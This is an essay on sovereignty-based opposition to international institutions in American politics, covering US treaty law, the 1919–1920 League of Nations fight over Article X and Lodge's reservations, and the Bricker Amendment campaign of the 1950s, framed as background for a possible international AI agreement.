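# Sovereignty-based opposition to international institutions in American politics, and what it implies for an AI agreement

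## The objection and the American law of treaties

Opposition to international institutions on grounds of national sovereignty recurs in American politics. It helped keep the United States out of the League of Nations in 1920 and has since shaped American policy towards the United Nations, international courts, weapons inspections, trade tribunals and climate agreements. Its supporters, most of them conservatives, believe these institutions make decisions that belong to the American people and the officials they elect under the Constitution. An international agreement on artificial intelligence would need American consent through the same legal channels and would probably face many of the same arguments.

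Sovereigntism is the view that the United States should refuse international commitments that move decisions about Americans to bodies Americans do not control. A critic of the view, the law professor Spiro (2000), popularized the label in *The New Sovereigntists*, applying it to legal scholars and think-tank analysts who had turned an old popular suspicion of such commitments into constitutional arguments.

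An isolationist opposes involvement abroad as such, while a sovereigntist may favour alliances, wars and trade deals. Spiro conceded that the sovereigntist school did not oppose international engagement and that it accepted free-trade agreements so long as they stuck to trade. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who led the fight against the League, drew the same distinction in 1919, when he told a Boston audience that he was not against every league of nations. *The Sovereignty Wars* (2017), by the foreign policy scholar Stewart Patrick, recounts that Lodge wanted the country to join others for great purposes but not to "submit her to a vote of other nations".

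Sovereigntism also differs from dislike of what a treaty requires, because the sovereigntist objects to who decides. A senator who wants to keep testing nuclear weapons has a reason to vote against a test ban no matter who administers it, and would vote against the same ban in an American statute. Politicians mix the two objections in debate, partly because sovereignty is the more stirring argument. Patrick complains that they play "the sovereignty card" to avoid discussing a treaty's merits. A speech about sovereignty is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that sovereignty decided the speaker's vote.

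### Authority, autonomy and influence

People who argue about sovereignty often mean different things by it. Patrick distinguishes three meanings. Authority is the state's exclusive and legitimate right to make rules. For the United States, this means that the Constitution is supreme and Americans govern themselves under it. Autonomy is the state's ability to make and carry out decisions independently. Influence is its actual ability to advance its interests and shape its fate. Patrick draws the three as the corners of a triangle because gaining more of one often means giving up some of another.

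The Chemical Weapons Convention is one of his examples. By ratifying it, the United States lost some autonomy, because it gave up an entire class of weapons, but it gained influence over their spread that it could not have achieved alone. On his account, the United States kept its authority because it joined by its own constitutional procedure.

Some would score the treaty differently. The law professor John Yoo argued that it gave powers to officials whom the American executive had not appointed, though the Constitution requires it to, and the former judge Robert Bork argued that its inspections breached the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. Spiro rejects both claims, but they show that two people can accept the triangle and still disagree about which corner a given treaty touches.

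They can also disagree about what they would give up. In Patrick's sketch, a liberal internationalist will give up autonomy, and conceivably even authority, to solve a shared problem. A great-power nationalist thinks the solution is not worth the lost freedom of action. A constitutional originalist may refuse the bargain because the international body does not answer to American voters.

### The democratic case and its critics

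The fullest version of the originalist's argument comes from Jeremy Rabkin, who taught government at Cornell for many years. Rabkin (2005), in *Recalling the Case for Sovereignty*, starts from the point that governments, unlike other organisations, may imprison people and send armed men to subdue them. He argues that the first purpose of sovereignty is to put that power under constitutional control, and that the American Constitution does so with named offices, elections and fixed procedures for making law.

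An ordinary treaty fits this scheme. It must be consistent with the Constitution, and the government that made it can repudiate it, much as Congress can repeal a statute. Rabkin objects when an international body claims priority over those constitutional organs' later decisions. He offers the European Union as a warning. Its member states created it by treaty, but its Court of Justice has asserted the power to override their constitutions.

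Rabkin finds the same thinking in the United Nations. In the 1990s the Security Council set up war crimes tribunals by its own vote, without a new treaty, and the tribunals did not provide the jury trial that the Bill of Rights guarantees. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a major human rights covenant, claimed that a state could be bound even by clauses it had expressly declined to accept. One clause of that covenant requires limits on "propaganda for war", which would conflict with American free speech law. If American courts accepted such claims, he argues, the country would have a new kind of legislation that "requires no direct vote by American legislators".

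This objection is compatible with accepting international rules. In a later essay, *The Meaning of Sovereignty*, Rabkin (2007) says that sovereign states do live under rules in dealing with each other. But in hard cases, such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq, he argues that governments agree that limits exist and disagree about how they apply. Nations then decide for themselves, because there is no accepted international method for settling such disputes.

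John Bolton, who later served as George W. Bush's ambassador to the United Nations, made the case more combatively. Bolton (2000), in *Should We Take Global Governance Seriously?*, divided the field into "Americanists" and "Globalists" and accused the Globalists of harming both popular sovereignty and constitutionalism, and the country's flexibility and power. In Patrick's terms, these are harms to authority and autonomy respectively. According to Wahl's review of Bolton's 2010 book, *How Barack Obama is Endangering our National Sovereignty*, Bolton defined sovereignty as Americans' control over their own government. By that definition, "sharing" sovereignty with an organisation that other nations also influence necessarily reduces it.

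This objection rests on the idea that sovereignty belongs to the people who adopted the Constitution. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Sovereignty or Submission* (2011) calls this idea "Philadelphian" and contrasts it with the "Westphalian" idea that supreme authority rests with the monarch or the state. On the Philadelphian view, a president and Senate who hand power to an outside body are giving away something that doesn't belong to them.

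Critics answer that joining a treaty is a use of sovereignty. Patrick argues that the United States enters by its own choice and for its own reasons, and always keeps the right to leave, even if leaving would have drawbacks. It has rarely transferred real authority to anyone. It usually trades away some autonomy, and a government that refuses every such trade ends up with less control over its fate, because it cannot stop epidemics or weapons proliferation alone. The Harvard president A. Lawrence Lowell, Lodge's opponent in the 1919 debate, made a legal version of this argument. He said that practically every treaty limits some power that Congress might otherwise use, so if that were a constitutional defect, every treaty the country had made would be void.

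The Yale law professor Hathaway (2022) objects to treating "global governance" as a single target. The term covers many separate legal arrangements, among them the International Monetary Fund, NATO, the International Criminal Court and the International Coffee Organization. An argument that works against a criminal court may not work against a coffee agreement.

Spiro goes further than either, and his argument is harder to defend. He agrees that member states tightly control international organisations, and adds that a country which stays out loses its say in rules that will affect it anyway. He also predicted that globalisation would force the United States to comply with international norms whatever the Senate did, because foreign governments, investors and consumers could put pressure directly on American companies and individual states. His main example was the death penalty. European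 companies had $38 billion invested in Texas, and he expected the loss of factories and conventions to reduce support for the executions that most offended foreign opinion.

The record since then is mixed at best. In 2005 the United States stopped executing people for crimes committed as juveniles, but it did so through a Supreme Court ruling that cited world opinion in support, which is close to the route Rabkin had warned about. The broader prediction has fared badly, since the United States was leaving international bodies in 2025 and 2026. Spiro also gives sovereigntists some of their best material by welcoming the prospect of outsiders getting around elected federal officials.

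Patrick and Rabkin are closer than their language suggests. Both accept treaties that the United States makes by its own procedures and can leave. They disagree about how well international organisations can be controlled while the United States belongs to them. Patrick grants that these organisations can start to act independently of their members, because members delegate work to a permanent staff and pool their votes with other governments. He thinks that transparency, outside watchdogs, expiry dates and the threat of exit can limit this. Rabkin has much less faith in such safeguards. If this is where they disagree, a sovereigntist like Rabkin should worry much less about a treaty whose text states all its obligations than about one that creates a body able to write new obligations later.

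### How the United States makes and leaves treaties

How much control Americans keep after joining an international agreement depends heavily on domestic law. The standard guide to that law is Mulligan's *International Law and Agreements* (2023), from the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress.

The executive branch negotiates and signs treaties. Under modern practice, signing a treaty does not usually bind a country to its terms, but it does create a duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty lasts until the country ratifies the treaty or makes clear that it will not. A government can end the duty by "unsigning", which means notifying the treaty's depositary (the office that keeps the official text and records) that it does not intend to ratify. The duty comes from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the United States has never ratified,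 although American courts and presidents treat much of it as binding custom.

The Senate must then give its advice and consent, which requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. George Washington took the word "advice" literally and went to the Senate in August 1789 to consult it about treaties with the southern Indian nations. Observers reported that he left vowing never to return for that purpose, and later presidents have generally negotiated treaties before consulting the Senate.

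The Senate has recovered some of its lost role by attaching conditions to its consent. A reservation changes what the United States owes under the treaty and needs the other parties' acceptance. An understanding records how the United States reads a clause, and a declaration states a position on a related issue. The Senate can also impose domestic requirements. For example, when it consented to a food aid convention signed in 1999, it specified that nothing in the convention required or authorised any action the Constitution prohibits. The president cannot ratify a treaty without accepting such conditions.

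The president ratifies treaties, although newspapers often say the Senate does. The president completes ratification by exchanging or depositing a formal instrument, and may decline to do so even after the Senate has approved the treaty.

By the estimates Mulligan cites, more than 90 per cent of US international agreements are executive agreements, which the president makes without a two-thirds Senate vote. Some rest on an act of Congress passed by ordinary majorities in both houses, as the North American Free Trade Agreement did. Others rest on an earlier treaty or, like the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War, on the president's own constitutional powers. Presidents also issue joint statements and similar instruments that create no legal obligation.

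Courts have never settled which subjects require a treaty. Yoo has argued that arms control, alliances and human rights do, because they fall outside the powers that the Constitution gives Congress. Other scholars consider an agreement approved by both houses a complete substitute for a treaty. Sovereigntists care about the question because the two-thirds rule is their strongest defence, and an executive agreement avoids it.

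A treaty does not always have direct effect in American courts. Judges apply a self-executing treaty as they would a statute. A treaty that is not self-executing still binds the United States towards other countries, but it gives nobody a claim in an American court until Congress passes a law to carry it out. The Supreme Court decided *Medellín v. Texas* on this distinction in 2008. The Senate often declares in advance that a treaty is not self-executing. It did so with the covenant that troubles Rabkin, so the Human Rights Committee's opinions do not operate as law in American courts.

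Self-executing treaties rank below the Constitution, as a plurality of the Supreme Court said in *Reid v. Covert* (1957), and above state law, as the controversial decision in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) made clear. They have the same rank as federal statutes. When a treaty and a statute conflict, courts first try to read them so that both can stand. If that fails, the later one prevails, a rule the Supreme Court laid down in the 1880s. Congress can therefore cancel a treaty's domestic effect by passing an ordinary law, although the United States will still be in breach of its obligations to its treaty partners.

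The Constitution describes how to enter a treaty but not how to leave one. In practice, presidents withdraw on their own. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. Congress has since tried to prevent unilateral withdrawal from one treaty, with a December 2023 law that forbids the president to leave NATO without a two-thirds vote of the Senate or an act of Congress.

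American treaty law favours the critics on the question of authority, because an ordinary treaty cannot amend the Constitution, and Congress and the president can both undo its effects. But these rules also make the United States a less reliable partner, since other governments know that a single election can end an agreement they negotiated.

### Seven objections

Opponents of particular treaties seldom argue about sovereignty in the abstract. Their arguments fall into seven types, and most treaties attract several at once.

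- The *constitutional supremacy objection* is that a treaty could override the Constitution, the Bill of Rights or the powers of the states.
- The *supranational body objection* is that an international organisation would make rules for Americans who cannot vote it out.
- The *foreign court objection* is that judges or arbitrators outside the American legal system would judge Americans or American law.
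- The *foreign inspectors objection* is that officials of other states or of an international body would search American premises.
- The *unequal burden objection* is that a treaty binds the United States while rivals or poorer states are exempt or cheat.
- The *freedom of action objection* is that a treaty would stop the United States from using force or power when it needs to.
- The *funding objection* is that Americans pay for bodies that work against them.

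Unlike the other objections, the unequal burden objection could come from someone with no worries about sovereignty, because it concerns the terms of the bargain and would apply even if Americans ran every institution involved. Negotiators can try to meet it with better terms, but better terms alone will not satisfy a senator who objects to foreign judges or to an unelected rule-making body, because that senator wants a different decision-maker.

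## The League of Nations fight, 1919–1920

Republican senators had already made most of their arguments against the League several years earlier, when debating two treaties that a Republican president had negotiated. On 3 August 1911, William Howard Taft's administration signed agreements with Britain and France to submit nearly all future disputes to arbitration. Earlier arbitration treaties had made exceptions for national honour and vital interests. Taft's treaties omitted these exceptions, as Fordham and Flynn (2022) recount in *Everything Old Is New Again*, and his administration meant the treaties as models for a wider system with many members.

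If the two governments disagreed about whether a dispute was "justiciable", meaning suitable for arbitrators to decide on legal principles, a Joint High Commission of three members from each country would settle the question. Taft explained that either government could delay the commission's first meeting for a year, and that the commissioners would hear both sides, take sworn testimony and report.

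Theodore Roosevelt attacked the treaties in print before the negotiators had finished them. He would have accepted one with Britain, but he thought Mexico, Germany or Japan might commit outrages that called for war unless they made amends. He also praised his own seizure of the Dominican Republic's customs houses in 1904, and he expected arbitrators to rule against actions of that kind.

The naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan described the problem more precisely in a letter to Roosevelt. The Monroe Doctrine, declared in 1823, was the American policy of keeping European powers from interfering in the Americas. Mahan had concluded that settled principles of international law covered it and that "they apply against the Monroe Doctrine", so honest arbitrators would have to rule against the United States. His worry differed from the usual objection to foreign courts, which is that the judges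 will be biased.

In the Senate, Henry Cabot Lodge warned that the treaties might stop the United States from using force to prevent a Japanese naval base in Mexico. Other Republicans worried about Panama's break from Colombia and about special American rights in Cuba. In March 1912 the Senate removed the commission clause, added exceptions, and approved what remained by 76 votes to 3, according to a press cable in Papers Past's *Emasculated by the Senate*. Taft doubted that the amended treaties were a step forward and never completed ratification.

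### Article X and the decision for war

Woodrow Wilson, a Democrat, brought a first draft of the League's Covenant home from Paris in February 1919. The final text was part of the Treaty of Versailles, which the Allies and Germany signed that June. Republicans had won control of the Senate, and Henry Cabot Lodge was majority leader and chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee.

He objected most to Article X. The article, reprinted in Arizona State University's *Covenant of League of Nations and Lodge Reservations* (2021), committed members to "respect and preserve" every other member's territory and independence against external aggression. If such aggression occurred or was threatened, the League's Council would advise members how to fulfil that obligation.

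Lodge explained the danger most fully in a Senate speech on 12 August 1919, collected in *The Treaty of Versailles* (1919), by Lodge, Knox and colleagues. He argued that each country made the pledge individually, so the United States would owe its help whether or not the League or any other member acted. He refused to distinguish legal obligations from moral ones, because he held that almost every treaty rests on good faith. If a member under attack asked for troops, he concluded, Congress would keep its constitutional power to declare war but "would have no choice if acting in good faith", and its vote would be "a mockery of independent action".

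Lodge's example was the King of the Hejaz, in Arabia, whose forces had just lost a battle to the Wahhabis. The king was a League member and could demand American soldiers. Lodge admitted that the king was unlikely to do so, since Britain could look after him, but was unwilling to give him the right to ask. Lodge also pointed out that if China tried to recover Shantung, the province where the treaty had given Japan Germany's former rights, Article X would put the United States on Japan's side.

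A. Lawrence Lowell had already replied in his Boston debate with Lodge that March. In Patrick's account, Lowell said that the Covenant did not automatically commit members to go to war over aggression and that the Council could not give orders. Members had no duty to accept its advice unless the whole Council agreed, including the American representative. This rebuts the idea that foreigners would command American troops, but it does not address Lodge's later argument that the promise itself created the duty.

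Lodge's speech contains a better reply to the objection that the guarantee would take away Congress's war power. He said he had never doubted the country's right to guarantee another nation's borders, and noted that it had already done so for Panama. If that guarantee left Congress's war power intact, a guarantee to the League's members did too. The remaining objection was that promising so much to so many countries at once would limit the country's freedom of action.

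### What the reservations would have changed

Wilson had already tried to meet some of the criticism. In March 1919, 39 senators and senators-elect, more than enough to defeat the treaty, announced that they would not accept the first draft. He went back to Paris and obtained changes. The final Covenant let members withdraw, mentioned the Monroe Doctrine, and barred the Council from making recommendations on purely domestic matters.

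Lodge objected to all three provisions because the League would decide what they meant. He set out fourteen conditions in *The Senate and the League of Nations* (1925), and the main ones returned those decisions to Washington.

The *withdrawal* reservation concerned Article I, which allowed a member to leave on two years' notice if it had fulfilled all its international obligations. Lodge read this to mean that the League would decide by unanimous vote whether a member had done so, which would let one hostile government keep the United States in. His reservation made the United States the sole judge of whether it had met its obligations. It also let Congress give notice by concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature. The Senate adopted the reservation by 50 votes to 35 (Voteview, *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 75*, 1919).

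The reservation on *domestic questions* dealt with Article XV, which covered "any dispute likely to lead to a rupture". Under that article, the Council could make no recommendation if it found that international law left the matter to one country alone. Lodge objected that international law contained no list of such matters, and that even California's school laws had caused a serious international dispute. Either party could also take a dispute to the Assembly, where all members sat, and neither party would then have a vote. His reservation left the United States alone to decide what was domestic, and named immigration, labour and the tariff among other subjects. He cared most about immigration, and said that a country that could not control it without appeal "has ceased to be a sovereign nation". He had told the Boston audience that this power protected the country from "a flood of Japanese,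 Chinese, and Hindu labor", so his insistence that the United States decide was closely tied to the immigration policy he wanted.

The Covenant stated that nothing in it affected "regional understandings" like the Monroe Doctrine. The British delegation then explained that the League could settle any dispute about the doctrine's meaning. Lodge's reservation placed the doctrine wholly outside the League's jurisdiction and left its interpretation to the United States alone.

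The reservation on Article X went furthest. Under it, the United States would assume no obligation to defend any country, or to use its forces under any article of the treaty, unless Congress voted to do so in the particular case. Lodge later said that the United States would still have to respect other members' borders itself, but would not have to protect them against other countries.

Several of the remaining reservations raised issues that came up again in later disputes. Under one, the United States owed the League no money until Congress appropriated it, an early form of the funding objection. Under another, the United States would not be bound by votes in which a member and its dominions had together cast more than one ballot, because the British Empire had six votes in the Assembly and the United States had one. The Senate also required three of the four main allies (Britain, France,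 Italy and Japan) to accept the reservations before ratification took effect.

On 18 November 1919, Voteview records, even this Senate voted 56–36 against a further reservation that would have let the United States withhold from arbitration or the Council any question that it thought touched its honour or interest. The reservation resembled the old exception that Taft had left out in 1911.

### Irreconcilables, reservationists and Wilson's supporters

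The Senate had 49 Republicans and 47 Democrats. Most Democrats followed Wilson and wanted the treaty without Lodge's conditions. Historian Thomas Bailey's *Woodrow Wilson Wouldn't Yield* divides the Republicans into about twenty "strong reservationists" led by Lodge, about twelve "mild reservationists" who would have settled for weaker conditions, and about a dozen "irreconcilables" who opposed the League in any form.

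William Borah of Idaho spoke for the irreconcilables. He told Lodge that he would vote for every reservation, to improve the treaty in case it passed, and then vote against the treaty. *The League of Nations* (Borah, 1919) gives his reasons for thinking no reservation could be enough. He argued that an American on the Council would help decide questions of war, and that once this delegate had agreed to send troops, Congress would have only a "bare technical right to refuse", which it would not dare to use. The unanimity rule did not reassure him, because Prussia, Austria and Russia had partitioned Poland unanimously. He also attacked the League as an alliance of empires that would hold down Korea, India, Egypt and Ireland by force.

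Many histories call this group isolationist, a label that became common only in the 1930s (Wertheim 2024, *Internationalism/Isolationism*). The label fits part of Borah's case, because he wanted no entanglement in European affairs on any terms. But he also made the sovereigntist argument that the treaty threatened Americans' right to govern themselves.

The moderates were much closer to each other. Lodge and Lowell debated the first draft of the covenant in Boston on 19 March 1919. Lowell defended it but called it "very defective in its drafting". He wanted to add clauses that would allow withdrawal on reasonable notice, keep foreign powers from acquiring territory in the Americas, and make clear that immigration and tariffs were internal affairs (Evening Public Ledger, *"Pact Is Sound," Dr. Lowell Says*, 1919). Lodge later wrote reservations on the same three subjects. When Lowell pressed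 him to say whether he would vote for an amended covenant, Lodge answered that he would support a league that promoted peace and did the United States no injustice. Coolidge, who moderated the debate, said the next day that there seemed to be "very little disagreement" (*Interview with Governor Coolidge regarding Lodge-Lowell Debate*, 1919).

That was a little generous, because Lodge and Lowell did differ over Article X. Lodge asked whether American families were ready to send their sons to defend every border on earth. Lowell answered that no nation would dare to attack another if all nations promised to fight an aggressor. The Harvard Gazette's *The great debate* (2004) also quotes a letter in which Lowell complained that Lodge wanted a league of some kind "but has not said what".

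### The votes

On 18 November 1919, Wilson, partly paralysed by a stroke that autumn, wrote to Gilbert Hitchcock, the Democratic leader in the Senate, that Lodge's resolution provided for "the nullification of the treaty", and asked the treaty's supporters to vote against it. The next day Democrats and irreconcilables together defeated the treaty with Lodge's reservations, and Republicans then defeated it without them. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center gives the vote totals for November, and Bailey gives those for the second attempt in March.

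| Vote | For | Against | Needed for two-thirds | Short by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 1919, with reservations | 39 | 55 | 63 | 24 |
| 19 November 1919, without reservations | 38 | 53 | 61 | 23 |
| 19 March 1920, with reservations | 49 | 35 | 56 | 7 |

Between the two dates, five Democrats and four Republicans met informally for two weeks to look for a compromise. According to *Reservations to the Treaty of Peace With Germany* (Lodge and Hitchcock, 1920), the group accepted four reservations unchanged and agreed on new wording for several others, including the one on domestic questions. They also softened the demand for allied consent, so that an ally's silence would count as acceptance.

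The talks failed over Article X and one phrase about the Monroe Doctrine. Democrats would accept the Monroe reservation if Lodge dropped the words making the United States the doctrine's sole interpreter, but he refused. He also rejected any change on Article X. Lodge had little room to compromise because, by Bailey's account, Borah had learned of the negotiations and threatened to have him replaced as majority leader.

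In March Wilson again told Democrats to vote no. This time 21 of them defied him and voted for the treaty with reservations, while 23 joined the irreconcilables against it.

### Sovereignty or Wilson's stubbornness

One explanation of the defeat is that the sovereignty objection was too strong. The objection was certainly sincere. Lodge had raised similar objections to the treaties of Taft, a fellow Republican, and the January talks broke down on the two points where Lodge thought the country would lose control of its own decisions. Fordham and Flynn find that nearly all Republicans backed most of the reservations and few Democrats did, which on its own might suggest that Republicans only wanted to hurt Wilson.

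The March 1920 vote counts against this explanation. With 84 senators voting, opponents needed 29 votes to block the treaty, and the irreconcilables had about twelve. Lodge and most other Republicans who shared his objections voted yes because the reservations had met those objections. The other 23 votes against came from Democrats who supported the League and were following Wilson's instructions. If seven of them had switched, the result would have been 56–28, exactly the two-thirds needed for ratification.

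Lowell reached the same conclusion in 1938. He thought the reservations looked harmless in hindsight, and that if Wilson had told his followers to accept them, the Senate would have approved the treaty "by an enormous majority". Hitchcock had urged Wilson to compromise before the November vote, and Wilson replied, "Let Lodge compromise!" Even seven more votes might not have been enough for ratification. Bailey thinks Wilson would almost certainly have shelved a treaty with Lodge's conditions attached.

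Wilson's refusal is the better explanation, but the allies might also have rejected the reservations, and Wilson never gave them the chance to answer. The Democratic senator Joseph Robinson predicted that Japan would never accept the one on Shantung, while Bailey thinks the allies needed American economic support too badly to refuse.

Wilson had a serious reason for refusing Lodge's reservations. Under the one on Article X, the United States would have joined the League as its most powerful member without promising to defend anyone. Robinson called this the nullification of the Covenant's "most vital provision". The failure of the January talks suggests that the gap over Article X was real, although Bailey says that the reservations Wilson had privately worked out with Hitchcock differed only slightly from Lodge's.

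The Republican position hardened after the defeat. Lodge had said he would support a suitably amended league, but every Republican platform from 1920 to 1936 objected to joining the League. The party division reappeared in later votes on the World Court.

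## The Bricker Amendment and the supremacy of the Constitution

The League's opponents had objected most to Article X, which concerned wars abroad. After 1945, when the Senate approved the United Nations Charter by 89 votes to 2, the argument shifted to what treaties could do at home. Conservatives feared that a president and two-thirds of the Senate could use a treaty to change American law, and perhaps the Constitution, without asking the House or the states. Senator John Bricker of Ohio, the Republican candidate for vice-president in 1944, spent much of the 1950s trying to amend the Constitution to prevent this.

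### How a treaty could change domestic law

The legal argument began with a 1913 law protecting migratory birds, which lower federal courts held Congress had no power to pass. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect the birds, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden from enforcing the new law. The Supreme Court ruled against the state in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), which meant that a treaty could allow Congress to do something the lower courts had said it could not do alone.

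Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's opinion caused as much alarm as the result. Under Article VI of the Constitution, federal laws are supreme if Congress makes them "in Pursuance" of the Constitution, but treaties are supreme if they are made "under the Authority of the United States". Holmes wrote that this authority might mean no more than the formal steps of making a treaty. On its own, that sentence suggests that a properly approved treaty could contain anything, but Holmes added that the treaty power did have limits and the bird treaty broke no express prohibition in the Constitution. His ruling was about powers reserved to the states and did not say a treaty could take away individual rights.

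The UN Charter made the case matter far more. In Articles 55 and 56, members pledged to promote human rights for everyone without distinction of race. California barred Japanese immigrants from owning land, and in 1950 a state appeals court ruled for one of them, Sei Fujii, holding that the Charter overrode the state's law. According to *Treaties, Human Rights, and Conditional Consent* (Bradley and Goldsmith, 2000), four US Supreme Court justices had seemed to favour a similar argument two years earlier. In 1952 California's highest court rejected the appeals court's reasoning because it found that the two articles were not self-executing. It struck down the land law under the Fourteenth Amendment instead.

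By then the UN was drafting covenants that would turn its Universal Declaration of Human Rights into binding treaties. Under *Missouri v. Holland*, a covenant might let Congress legislate on every right the covenant listed. If courts followed the *Fujii* appeals ruling, they could apply the covenant without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

John Foster Dulles, soon to be Eisenhower's secretary of state, extended the argument in a 1952 speech to lawyers in Louisville, telling them that treaties could "cut right across the rights given the people" by the Bill of Rights. Bricker's supporters quoted him for years. Dulles was right that treaties could shift power from the states to Washington, but case law offered much less support for his claim about the Bill of Rights.

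### The bar association and segregation

*The Movement for the Bricker Amendment* (Dielman, 1980) credits the American Bar Association with making the campaign national, because its support persuaded people that the danger was real. Frank Holman, a former president of the association, warned that a white motorist who accidentally killed a black child could face genocide charges in The Hague. This was a bad example, since the Genocide Convention applies only to people who intend to destroy a group. Bricker gave a stronger example, the UN's draft statute for an international criminal court, under which he said Americans could be tried abroad, in secret and without a jury. This was an early form of the foreign court objection.

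The fear that treaties would end segregation gave the campaign much of its force. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Remembering the Bricker Amendment* places that fear at the core of the opposition to the human rights treaties. In *The Death of Treaty Supremacy*, the law professor Sloss explains that the *Fujii* ruling caused such an uproar because, if the Charter overrode California's land law, it had presumably overridden the South's segregation laws too.

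This explains the Southern Democrats better than it explains Bricker's Republican allies, many of whom were angrier about the New Deal and the 1945 Yalta agreement with Stalin, which Franklin Roosevelt had made without a Senate vote. But the two motives are hard to separate, because a senator who defended states' powers against treaties also defended the state laws that a human rights treaty was most likely to override, many of which concerned race.

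### What the amendment would have done

Bricker introduced his best-known version, S.J. Res. 1, in January 1953. With 63 cosponsors he had exactly the two-thirds he needed if all 96 senators voted. The resolution had four main provisions:

- A treaty provision that denied or abridged any right listed in the Constitution would have no force.
- No treaty could allow a foreign power or international organisation to "supervise, control, or adjudicate" Americans' constitutional rights within the United States, or any other essentially domestic matter.
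- A treaty would become domestic law only when Congress passed legislation to that effect.
- Executive agreements would be subject to the same limits, and Congress would regulate how presidents made them.

The bar association preferred a text that Senator Arthur Watkins of Utah had introduced. Under what became known as its "which" clause, a treaty would become domestic law "only through legislation which would be valid in the absence of treaty". This would have reversed *Missouri v. Holland*, so that Congress could protect birds under a treaty only if it could also do so without one. The Judiciary Committee based its version of Bricker's resolution largely on Watkins's text, and the "which" clause was the most disputed part.

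Brownell (1953), Eisenhower's attorney general, went through the proposals clause by clause before the Senate committee and called them "both unnecessary and damaging". He considered the proposed protection for constitutional rights unnecessary because the Supreme Court had said repeatedly since the 1850s that a treaty could not violate the Constitution. He also explained that the framers had written "under the Authority of the United States", the wording that had puzzled Holmes, to cover treaties that predated the Constitution, above all the 1783 peace with Britain.

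Brownell's objection to the ban on international supervision was more practical. The ban would have cast doubt on a claims commission like the one set up with Mexico in 1868, which awarded Americans more than $4 million and Mexicans about $150,000. It would also have threatened the joint commission that controlled waters on the Canadian border, and an arrangement that let the World Health Organization add new drugs to a list that member states had to control. His most serious example was the American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international agency. International inspection was central to the plan, and he thought it would clearly conflict with the amendment.

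Brownell argued that the "which" clause would leave neither the federal government nor the states able to make treaties on subjects normally left to the states, since the Constitution forbids the states to make treaties at all. The United States would then lose ordinary agreements on extradition or on the right of foreigners to inherit land.

He also noted that if senators did not want a treaty to become domestic law automatically, the Senate could already make its consent conditional on the treaty not being self-executing.

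### The votes of February 1954

Eisenhower's position was narrower than his opponents suggested. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, he said in July 1953 that he would support an amendment stating simply that no treaty could supersede the Constitution, if that would calm people's fears. He would not accept one that disturbed the separation of powers. In January 1954 he wrote to Senate Republican leader William Knowland that adopting the amendment as it stood would signal to the world that the country "intends to withdraw from its leadership in world affairs".

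Because most Republican senators had cosponsored the amendment, Eisenhower needed Democrats to defeat it. Their leader, Lyndon Johnson, thought it would cripple the presidency but did not want his members to have to oppose it openly. He persuaded Walter George of Georgia, a conservative Democrat, to offer a milder substitute. Under George's text, no treaty or other agreement could conflict with the Constitution, and an executive agreement could not become domestic law without an act of Congress. The substitute left out the "which" clause and let treaties remain self-executing.

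According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Republicans first softened Bricker's resolution to suit Eisenhower. Bricker's attempt to restore much of his original text then failed 42–50, with thirteen of the nineteen Democrats who had cosponsored the amendment voting against him. The Senate then voted 61–30 to replace the softened resolution with George's text.

Several senators switched sides on final passage, including three Democrats who had promised Johnson their votes if he needed them, and Knowland, who unexpectedly voted in favour. The count stood at 60–30, exactly two-thirds, until Harley Kilgore of West Virginia returned to the chamber and voted no, which left it short of the two-thirds required.

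George's version of the Bricker Amendment failed by the often-cited one vote. Bricker's own text did not win even a simple majority. The Judiciary Committee later approved another version, but the full Senate never acted on it. TIME's *THE CONSTITUTION* reported that Bricker had written this version and Everett Dirksen of Illinois had sponsored it.

Eisenhower defeated the amendment, but his administration had to give up the human rights covenants. Dulles told senators during the 1953 hearings that it would not join them, and he repeated the promise in 1955. For more than twenty years afterwards, presidents sent the Senate no major new human rights treaty.

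### What the courts decided later

The Supreme Court addressed the fear that treaties could override the Bill of Rights in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Military courts had convicted two American women of murdering their husbands, both servicemen, on bases in England and Japan. The government relied partly on agreements with the host countries that let American military courts try such cases. The Court overturned both convictions because the women had not had a jury trial. Justice Hugo Black wrote for four justices that no agreement with a foreign country could free the government from the Constitution's prohibitions. Two others agreed with the result on narrower grounds, so Black's opinion lacked a majority. But it matched what the Court had said for a century, and lawyers now treat the point as settled.

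Black distinguished *Missouri v. Holland*, which concerned the powers of the states, and left it standing. The Court had a chance to reconsider that case in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond had spread toxic chemicals on a doorknob, a mailbox and a car door to hurt her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. She argued that Congress could not use a treaty to take over a matter that belonged to the local police.

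All nine justices sided with her, but six of them avoided the constitutional question. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress had not made clear that it meant the law to cover purely local crimes. Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas would have held that a treaty gives Congress no new power to legislate, the same limit that the "which" clause was meant to impose.

Bricker was right that a treaty could expand federal power over the states, but wrong that it could override the Bill of Rights. A treaty adds less to federal power now than it did in 1920, because the courts read Congress's power over interstate commerce much more broadly. Congress used that power in 1964 to ban racial discrimination in hotels and restaurants. American courts and statutes ended segregation without a UN covenant.

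### Conditions on human rights treaties

Jimmy Carter ended the United States' long abstention from human rights treaties in 1978 by sending four to the Senate with proposed conditions. The country eventually ratified four, though not the same ones: the Genocide Convention in 1988, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, and conventions against torture and racial discrimination in 1994. Bradley and Goldsmith describe a "remarkable consensus" between presidents and Senates of both parties that the country should join these treaties, but only with conditions.

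Some of the conditions protected constitutional rights. The United States refused to carry out the covenant's bans on war propaganda and hate speech where they would restrict speech its Constitution protects. Other conditions protected policies, including executing people for crimes they committed before the age of eighteen. The Senate declared three of the treaties not self-executing. It got a similar result for the Genocide Convention by forbidding the president to complete ratification until Congress had passed a law to implement the convention.

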